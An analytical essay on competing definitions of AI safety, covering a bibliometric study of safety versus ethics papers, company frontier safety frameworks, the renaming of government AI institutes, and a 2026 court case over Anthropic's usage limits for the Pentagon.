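Silva and Oduro interpret this using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all humanity. They think AI safety does something similar when it calls some harms catastrophes and others "bias". They set out three expectations, along with the results that would have counted against each, and all three held. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the conferences where safety research was growing, safety researchers to rely on measurements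 of models rather than evidence from people, and researchers to describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem.

The counts may also have a more ordinary explanation. Researchers on racial bias had their own conferences and vocabulary before most of these safety papers existed, and they may have kept using them. A count of abstracts can't show why a subject is missing from a field.

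### How far to trust the sorting

The language models sorted the papers in two stages. First, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability (which included explaining the decisions of narrow or deployed models), and everything else. It was instructed to keep doubtful cases as ethics or safety, and it kept 8,374 papers. Then a model with a much longer prompt judged whether ethics or safety was a main aim of each paper or a side note. Dropping the papers where it was a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and the 2,182 safety papers. The second model also recorded each paper's methods, its treatment of race, and any harm to people that the paper mentioned.

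Silva and Oduro checked these labels by giving samples to a model from a different family. They report both the plain rate of agreement, $p_o$, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The models agreed on whether ethics or safety was a main aim for 85 percent of papers. But most papers were labelled as having such an aim, so the models would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Agreement was higher on the labels behind the main findings, with a kappa of 0.70 for mentioning social harm and 0.91 for naming Black communities.

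One of the two researchers then settled 131 disagreements between the models by reading the titles and abstracts, and agreed with the study's labels in 96 cases. Agreement was lowest for the first stage, at 12 of 30, but all 18 mistakes were papers that should have been dropped, which the second stage is meant to catch. Because only one person judged the disagreements, it is unknown whether someone else would have made the same decisions. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both might have been wrong.

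None of this comes close to explaining the gap between 11 and 78 percent. It matters more for the claim that safety has overtaken ethics, because safety's lead in 2025 was only 69 papers and depends on the weakest label. The machine learning and language conferences alone provide stronger evidence, with 1,255 papers on safety and 836 on ethics.

### What survives a wider definition

The bigger problem is how narrowly Silva and Oduro defined safety. They counted a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition deliberately, because companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. Under their rules, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. A study of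 whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to Black patients would therefore usually count as ethics, even if the researchers considered it safety research.

The rule for recording harm pushes in the same direction. Catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people, so an abstract warning that AI might kill everybody could go down as mentioning no social harm. Ethics papers, on the other hand, are by definition about harms to people and groups. The gap between 11 and 78 percent is therefore close to a restatement of the definitions. (It is more surprising that 22 percent of ethics abstracts mention no such harm.)

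If safety takes its wide meaning and includes both classes, the share of papers that mention harm to people becomes

$$\frac{246 + 3{,}286}{2{,}182 + 4{,}226} \approx 55\%$$

If AI safety is defined widely enough to include ethics papers, the field moved away from social harm in relative terms between 2020 and 2025. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but their share of the combined total fell from 90 percent to 49 percent because research on highly capable systems grew much faster. So even the wide definition doesn't support the idea that the field has widened.

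Among papers narrowly classed as safety, the trend is better evidence than the level because the measure was the same in both periods. The share that mentioned harm to people was 10.6 percent in 2020–22 and 11.3 percent in 2023–25. This comparison would still miss any widening of concern through new papers on bias in language models, since the classifier would have classed most of those as ethics.

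Few safety papers mention race, and Silva and Oduro present this finding as independent of their class labels. That seems wrong, because the labels determine which papers count as safety papers. Two of their other measures avoid this problem. Of the 254 papers in either class that dealt substantially with race, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 percent of all the papers. Silva and Oduro also recorded the words each abstract used for the racial harm, regardless of the paper's class, and only three abstracts used the language of safety.

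That last number is the most direct evidence of whether the wide meaning has caught on. If researchers on racial bias had begun to call their subject safety, the vocabulary count should have found many of their papers, even among those the classifier had labelled as ethics. The number also includes several papers that discuss both ethics and harm from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that treat speakers of African American English unfairly. The count could have missed papers on race in the reliability and general classes, which nobody searched.

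The finding about methods also mostly holds, because the narrow definition restricts the subject of a safety paper but not its methods. A researcher could, for example, use volunteers to test whether a model helps beginners make a weapon. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people, 0.8 percent drew on systems in use and 0.4 percent audited a system, compared with about 10, 5 and 5 percent of ethics papers. Some of the difference comes from the mix of topics, since interpretability accounts for 35 percent of the safety papers and people who study the inside of a model seldom need volunteers.

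The safety research that these conferences publish is mostly technical work on models, and neither extinction nor social harm is its main subject. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These topics probably make up a larger share of safety research as a whole, because the count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

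### The same field under other definitions

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took a different starting point in their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and found a field that looked much broader. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

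Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk each one addressed. The most common risk was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by misspecified systems, weak control over a system's behaviour, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing conditions. They put the few papers on existential risk in the smallest category, undesirable behaviour. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making technology reliable, and that nobody should have to accept predictions of extinction to take part in it.

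Their evidence supports that conclusion about breadth, but none of the eight risks is discrimination or loss of rights. Privacy does appear within two of them, and the discussion mentions bias. The search would have found a paper on biased hiring software only if the paper used one of the chosen search terms. The reviewers also excluded work specific to one field of application, which could rule out much of the best evidence on social harm. A study of one hospital algorithm, for example, would probably not have qualified. They also stopped searching just before the sharp rise in safety papers that Silva and Oduro found.

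Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations and found that about 83 percent were within either safety or ethics. Their definition of safety was closer to the engineers'. They asked a language model to pick out research on making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. This included methods that make a chatbot less likely to produce harmful content, but not protection against ordinary cyberattacks. By this definition, the two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both.

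Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with entries in their own set, and comparing the labels shows how much the definition matters. They classified as ethics 81 percent of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, they classified only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics. Researchers apparently find it much easier to agree on what AI ethics is than on what AI safety is.

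The two communities are also less separate than one might conclude from the 83 percent figure. Roytburg and Miller measured what share of author pairs were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were linked, below the 21.5 percent expected if the labels made no difference. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors were linked, so ethics researchers were slightly less often linked to one another than to safety researchers. Some of the distance between the communities may therefore reflect how scattered ethics research is.

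The links between the safety and ethics fields depend on a few people, mostly because of the shape of the whole network. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the figure was still 53 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

Differing definitions also make surveys harder to compare. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, 68 percent said that the field should give AI safety higher priority, up from 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey. The newer survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. According to the paper, different definitions might explain some of the increase. Under the broad description, a researcher could support AI safety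 because they want more robust software, without having any view on superintelligence or discrimination.

The three paper counts differ on how large AI safety research is and how much of it concerns catastrophe, but none gives much reason to think that safety researchers have taken up social harm.

### What triggers safeguards at the main developers

Companies define safety more practically, through frontier safety frameworks that specify which dangers require them to act. Singhal would call this security, since each company sets its own standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" capability in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

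In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, partly because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

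Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers a similar set of weapons and cyber risks, as well as harmful manipulation, AI that could speed up AI research, and models that might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Much of the latest version (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, concerns risk reports and their review by outsiders.

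Most such frameworks don't cover discrimination, but Silva and Oduro found two exceptions among those they discuss. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

| Developer | Dangers its framework covers |
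|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, framework for legal compliance | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, accelerated AI research, misalignment |
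| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks |
| NVIDIA | Includes unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use |

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track help explain why discrimination rarely qualifies. A risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in about 2021.

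The harm from the hospital algorithm passes some of these tests. It was plausible, researchers measured it, and patients can't get back the care they missed. It is debatable whether unequal care across a whole country might gravely injure thousands. But the harm fails the requirement to be net new, because the algorithm was already causing it before 2021. That requirement makes sense for deciding which new capabilities to watch, but it also excludes almost any injustice that AI merely continues or makes easier, however many people suffer from it.

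### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters others

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was removing persuasion from the tracked categories. It would instead handle persuasion through limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

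Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety and security experts. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as models that evade their safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks, but noted that other companies did some of the things he criticised.

Five months later, Google moved the other way and added a category for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). To study the danger, the company's researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. They measured the volunteers' attitudes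 before and after, and looked for changes in behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the resulting capability level "exploratory".

Legal requirements then led OpenAI to cover a form of persuasion risk again. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its definition includes social harms such as election interference and damage to democratic processes. It also sets a lower bar for severity, counting a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.

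The return is only partial. The document divides cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of capability but gives no tiers for manipulation, so it sets no measured level of persuasive ability that would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because the damage depends on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches, but monitoring begins only once the model is in use. The OpenAI (2026) announcement also says the older framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

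### Social harm in the other company rules

A company's other policies and safety work may cover harms that its framework leaves out. OpenAI says in a footnote that its wider safety work covers many harms less severe than those in its framework, and Google DeepMind uses its framework alongside Google's general AI Principles. A limit on political campaigning, or an instruction about how a model should treat its users, can address a social harm without mentioning catastrophe.

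Some company documents use the word "safety" more broadly than others. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, puts the protection of young people under "Safety", next to the security of frontier models. It puts deepfakes and job losses under a separate heading about resilience in a changing world, so a fake nude of a teenager falls under resilience rather than safety.

These usage rules differ from the frameworks mainly in what happens when something goes wrong. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until it has reduced the risk enough. However, its leaders make the final decision, and it says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A usage rule is usually enforced later and against someone other than the company, such as a customer who loses access for running a covert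 political campaign.

Usage rules also do little to prevent harm that nobody intends. The hospitals that used the biased algorithm were trying to find patients who needed help, and a ban on deliberate discrimination would not have stopped them from using it. Rules about a model's behaviour could do more if the company tests whether the model follows them for different groups of people. OpenAI says it will publish its findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier model, but none of the three tracked categories would require it to check whether a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, or to delay the release if it did.

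## How governments widened the term and narrowed it again, 2023–2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023, planned to test advanced models for the kind of bias that most company frameworks leave out. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The United States renamed its own institute that June, and an international network of such bodies dropped the word "safety" from its name in December. How much of the work changed along with the names is less clear.

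### Bletchley and Biden's executive order

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Their joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with broad concerns, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy. The governments called these issues "critically important".

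The governments then turned to "particular safety risks" from frontier models. These were deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the possibility that the models would amplify disinformation. The agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk. The opening list includes "safety" as a separate item from fairness and privacy, which suggests that the drafters did not consider fairness part of safety. John Tasioulas complained that the declaration stretched safety to cover nearly every value, but his complaint fits the opening paragraphs much better than what the governments promised to do.

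President Biden had signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI two days before the summit. It required developers to share safety results and told federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. That phrase covered both kinds of work but left open whether civil rights were a matter of safety. The White House budget office later separated "safety-impacting" from "rights-impacting" AI. President Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

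### Institutes with a wide remit

The clearest official use of the wide meaning came on the summit's second day. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak's UK government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing. The first was whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons or run disinformation campaigns. The second, "societal impacts", included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased output, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The third was how well safeguards resisted attack, and the fourth was loss of control. Officials expected to do some of the work on societal impacts after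 a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. They also proposed research on how to measure effects spread thinly across society. Such effects belong to the outermost and least studied of the three layers in Weidinger and colleagues' testing plan.

The paper put both "AI safety and security" in scope. The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release one.

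The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency, at about the same time. In November 2024 the two institutes joined bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its mission statement named research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its four priorities. "Inclusion" meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development, not preventing discrimination by AI systems, and the statement mentions neither bias nor human rights. The network spread the word "safety" internationally but did little to spread the wide meaning Britain had given it a year before.

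### Three changes of name in 2025

Governments first dropped the word "safety" from their AI summits. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, still produced a statement on "AI safety science", but France called the third, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration. India called the next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

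Days after the Paris summit, on 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

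In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. This contradicts Meyer's conclusion that the institute had also dropped the risk of AI running amok, although his reading of the press release was reasonable because it does not mention loss of control. "Security" therefore included a danger that comes from the system itself, even without an attacker. The institute dropped much of the wide meaning of "safety" but kept what AI safety researchers call the narrow one.

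The US followed on 3 June, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and defend American companies from what Lutnick considered unnecessary regulation abroad. On paper, this remit was narrower than the British one, because the statement does not mention loss of control and the word "demonstrable" would count against any risk that nobody has yet shown to exist.

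Observers of the US institute disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick's task list partly supports both readings. CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements with developers and also took on the job of promoting American dominance in international standards.

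After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, which explains little. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", and describes the members' methods instead of the harm they want to prevent. That probably made it easier for governments with different ideas about harm to stay in the network.

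### The scope of the two international reports

The Bletchley governments also agreed to commission a regular scientific review, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so their chapters are easy to compare.

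| Type of risk | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

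In the second report, bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the research gap no longer have their own sections. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" from the most advanced capabilities. This is a sensible way to keep a long report up to date, since evidence about dangerous capabilities changes every few months, faster than evidence about biased hiring software. But its effect is similar to that of OpenAI's "net new" requirement, which removes harms because they are already familiar.

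The second report still covered more than security, including social harms that can occur without an attacker. It kept a chapter on jobs and added one on human autonomy, which deals with issues such as people's reliance on AI for thinking and for company.

Ministers used the first report selectively. In a letter explaining the renaming to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the report's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves. He also told her that the institute would not focus on bias, which the report had covered in the same chapter as loss of control.

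### Arguments for narrowing

Kyle's most interesting argument for the change, made at the Munich conference, was that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they are scientists and not politicians. The argument has some merit. In the CV-screening example, an analyst could measure the age gap without being able to say whether it was unfair. A government laboratory that publicly judged fairness might seem to be taking a political side.

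However, the argument does not remove politics from the institute's other work. Chemists can measure how much a model helps somebody make a nerve agent, but deciding how much help is tolerable depends on values too, as Singhal's account of safety implies. An institute could also measure differences in how a model treats ethnic groups and leave ministers or courts to decide what to do about them, since Kyle's objection applies much less to measuring bias than to ruling on it.

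Another argument is that a small institute should do what nobody else can. The 2023 policy paper pointed out that only governments can run tests that require secret knowledge about national security. University researchers can study a chatbot's stereotypes, but they can't easily check its advice against classified information about weapons. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan put the institute's technical staff at "over a hundred" in October 2026. A specialist assigned to study bias can't spend that time on the risk of biological weapons, and few other organisations could do that work instead. This is the best reason for narrowing the institute's work, but it is a reason to leave bias to others, not to stop treating it as a matter of safety.

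Kyle and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also denied that much had changed. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security". In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched priorities that the team had always had. They were partly right. Three of the four testing areas in the 2023 plan concerned misuse, safeguards or loss of control. The AI Safety Institute's review of its first year, published before the renaming, lists impacts on society last among the subjects of its tests, after cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous agents and safeguards. But the government would have had no reason to announce that the institute would not focus on bias if bias had never been part of its work.

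The American case for the change was more hostile. Lutnick claimed that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The wording is strange because his complaint is about national security rather than safety, yet the same statement makes national security the test that AI systems must meet. Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the old institute, which worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to block a product or remove anyone's speech.

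A better version of the argument is that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice. If a government institute publishes a test for misinformation, large customers may start to demand good scores, and developers may then train their models to avoid disputed political claims. Officials' opinions about truth would then affect what millions of people read, without any law being passed. That risk is a reason to be careful about which tests a government writes, but it hardly justifies ignoring whether a model gives different medical advice to Black and white patients, since improving the advice for the worse-off group would not censor anyone.

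The US government also addressed the political content of AI output. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". Two months later CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Such testing is research on a social harm, which had become suspect as safety work, but CAISI could do it as security work because Lutnick's list includes "malign foreign influence".

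### Arguments against narrowing

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI's social effects, objected that the government was abandoning its promise to deal with certain risks. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Kyle had said the new name was partly meant to build public confidence, so the two disagreed about what the public fears. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

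Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether anyone else would take over the work. Kyle answered ten days later that the department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The Challenge, a competition for projects to reduce discrimination, had opened in 2023 with about £400,000 to share among the winners. A single grant from the renamed institute's first research fund could be worth up to £200,000, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The government was therefore still working on bias, but on a very small scale, and neither the Challenge nor the assurance work gave officials the early access to frontier models that the institute had.

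Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute feared instead that piecemeal testing "under the banner of security" would give frontier models in military use official approval before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate the weaknesses of these systems, including the risk that adversaries could extract sensitive training data, and did not ask for bias to return to its work. But she wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI model, Claude, could help public services. The government was now both a partner of the company and a tester of its models.

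Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer than Birtwistle's, because adding bias to the institute's remit would not resolve it. A model can pass a test of whether it helps terrorists and still be too unreliable to use in a war, and calling both questions "security" makes the difference easy to miss.

### What the British institute published afterwards

The institute's later research tests the claim that its work would not change. Its largest social study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions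 made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

A body with "security" in its name was studying persuasion, a danger to democracy that OpenAI had removed from the tracked categories in its main framework eight months earlier. The research was too large to plan in a few weeks, and some of it may have begun under the body's old name.

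Other social research came later. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. In April 2026 the institute released a paper, filed under "Human Influence", on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found that sycophancy depended on how users phrased their messages. The following month the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on "societal resilience".

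Of the six societal impacts in the 2023 plan, psychological effects, manipulation and damage to democracy were still being studied after the change of name. Biased output and systemic discrimination were no longer a stated focus, and none of the studies above measures whether a model treats one group worse than another. Kyle did not exclude privacy, but none of these studies focuses on it either. The harms still being studied are mostly ones that a hostile government or a careless company could cause to the whole population, while those that were dropped fall mainly on minorities.

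In late 2026 British politicians were again using broader language. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published that October, Narayan (2026) said that the government's responsibility began with "protecting people from new social harms", citing the ban on AI-made intimate images, and called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". But the minister said social harms were for legislation and other ministers to address, and gave the institute the job of understanding how powerful systems behave and helping to set technical standards.

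A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put both words in the subtitle of its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British rules for "AI safety", and the first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wanted the government to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them, which would move the standard from the developer to the public, as Singhal's definition of safety requires. It also asked for a digital rights framework with remedies for people whom AI harms. These are recommendations, and at the time the institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation to see a model before release.

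### China and Japan

The term narrowed mainly in Britain and the United States. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, the institutes in Singapore and Canada still had "safety" in their names (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026), though France's had "security".

Japan's AI Safety Institute adopted the wide meaning. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) describes AI safety as a condition with six elements: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Evaluators who follow the guide look for toxic output, misinformation and unfair treatment as well as weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Security is therefore one part of AI safety in Japan, much as Leveson proposed for engineering. The definition is plainly flawed because it lists safety as an element of itself.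 The guide is voluntary, so a Japanese company can ignore the section on fairness without breaking a rule.

China moved towards a longer list of harms while Britain and America were shortening theirs. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose Chinese title uses *anquan*, a word that can mean either "safety" or "security". The first edition separates risks within the technology, such as biased algorithms, poisoned data and stolen models, from risks in its use. Risks in use include cyberattacks, "information cocoons" in which people see only what they already agree with, worsening discrimination, and the possibility that AI will one day escape human control.

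The second edition, in September 2025, added a third group for the indirect effects of using AI. This group covers lost jobs, pressure on resources, harm to education, and people's emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The edition also discusses loss of control at greater length. It makes both changes that advocates of a wide meaning ask for, with more kinds of harm on the list and more attention to the society around the model.

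But a wide definition doesn't necessarily protect rights. The Chinese framework also counts threats to "ideological security" and challenges to the existing social order among the risks of AI. A developer could reduce those risks by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss criticism of the government. The American charge that safety rules can serve as censorship is therefore a fair warning about how governments can use a broad definition of harm, even though Lutnick aimed it at an institute with no power to impose such rules. Whoever writes the list of risks decides whether "social harm" means harm to people or inconvenience to the state, and citizens in China have few ways to challenge that list.

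### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The central question in a 2026 American court case was whether a company could be a security risk because it limited how its AI was used. Anthropic sold its model Claude for national security work, but its contracts prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits fit the wide meaning of safety, and the limit on surveillance also protected a right to privacy. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline.

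According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, ordering every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier might withdraw its product when soldiers depended on it. Officials pointed out that Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they also cited an episode in which an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote switch for turning the model off.

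The government's best argument is that Anthropic's managers, whom nobody elected, should not choose which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop unlawful surveillance. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised a California judge's August ruling in Anthropic's favour for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. However, surveillance law was written before software could read millions of people's messages at once, so "lawful" may be a weak limit. The Pentagon could also have avoided depending on Anthropic by buying from another supplier, without labelling Anthropic a threat.

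The courts reached different conclusions because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court, which had called the government's record "slim", set aside a designation made under an older procurement statute. In that lawsuit, Anthropic had argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

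On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation made under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It agreed that the company's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

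In her dissent, Judge Henderson read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, because it appears alongside terms such as "sabotage" in the statute. She argued that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that any contractor replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

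The judges were in effect arguing about the intent test. Lin and colleagues define security as resisting intentional attacks, and a supplier that openly enforces its contract has not attacked anyone. Under the majority's reading, a security risk does not require an adversary, so a safeguard that protects the public from surveillance can count as a defect because it makes the product less available to its buyer. The ruling interprets one procurement law and does not define AI safety in general, but it gives Pentagon suppliers a strong reason not to write such safeguards into their contracts.

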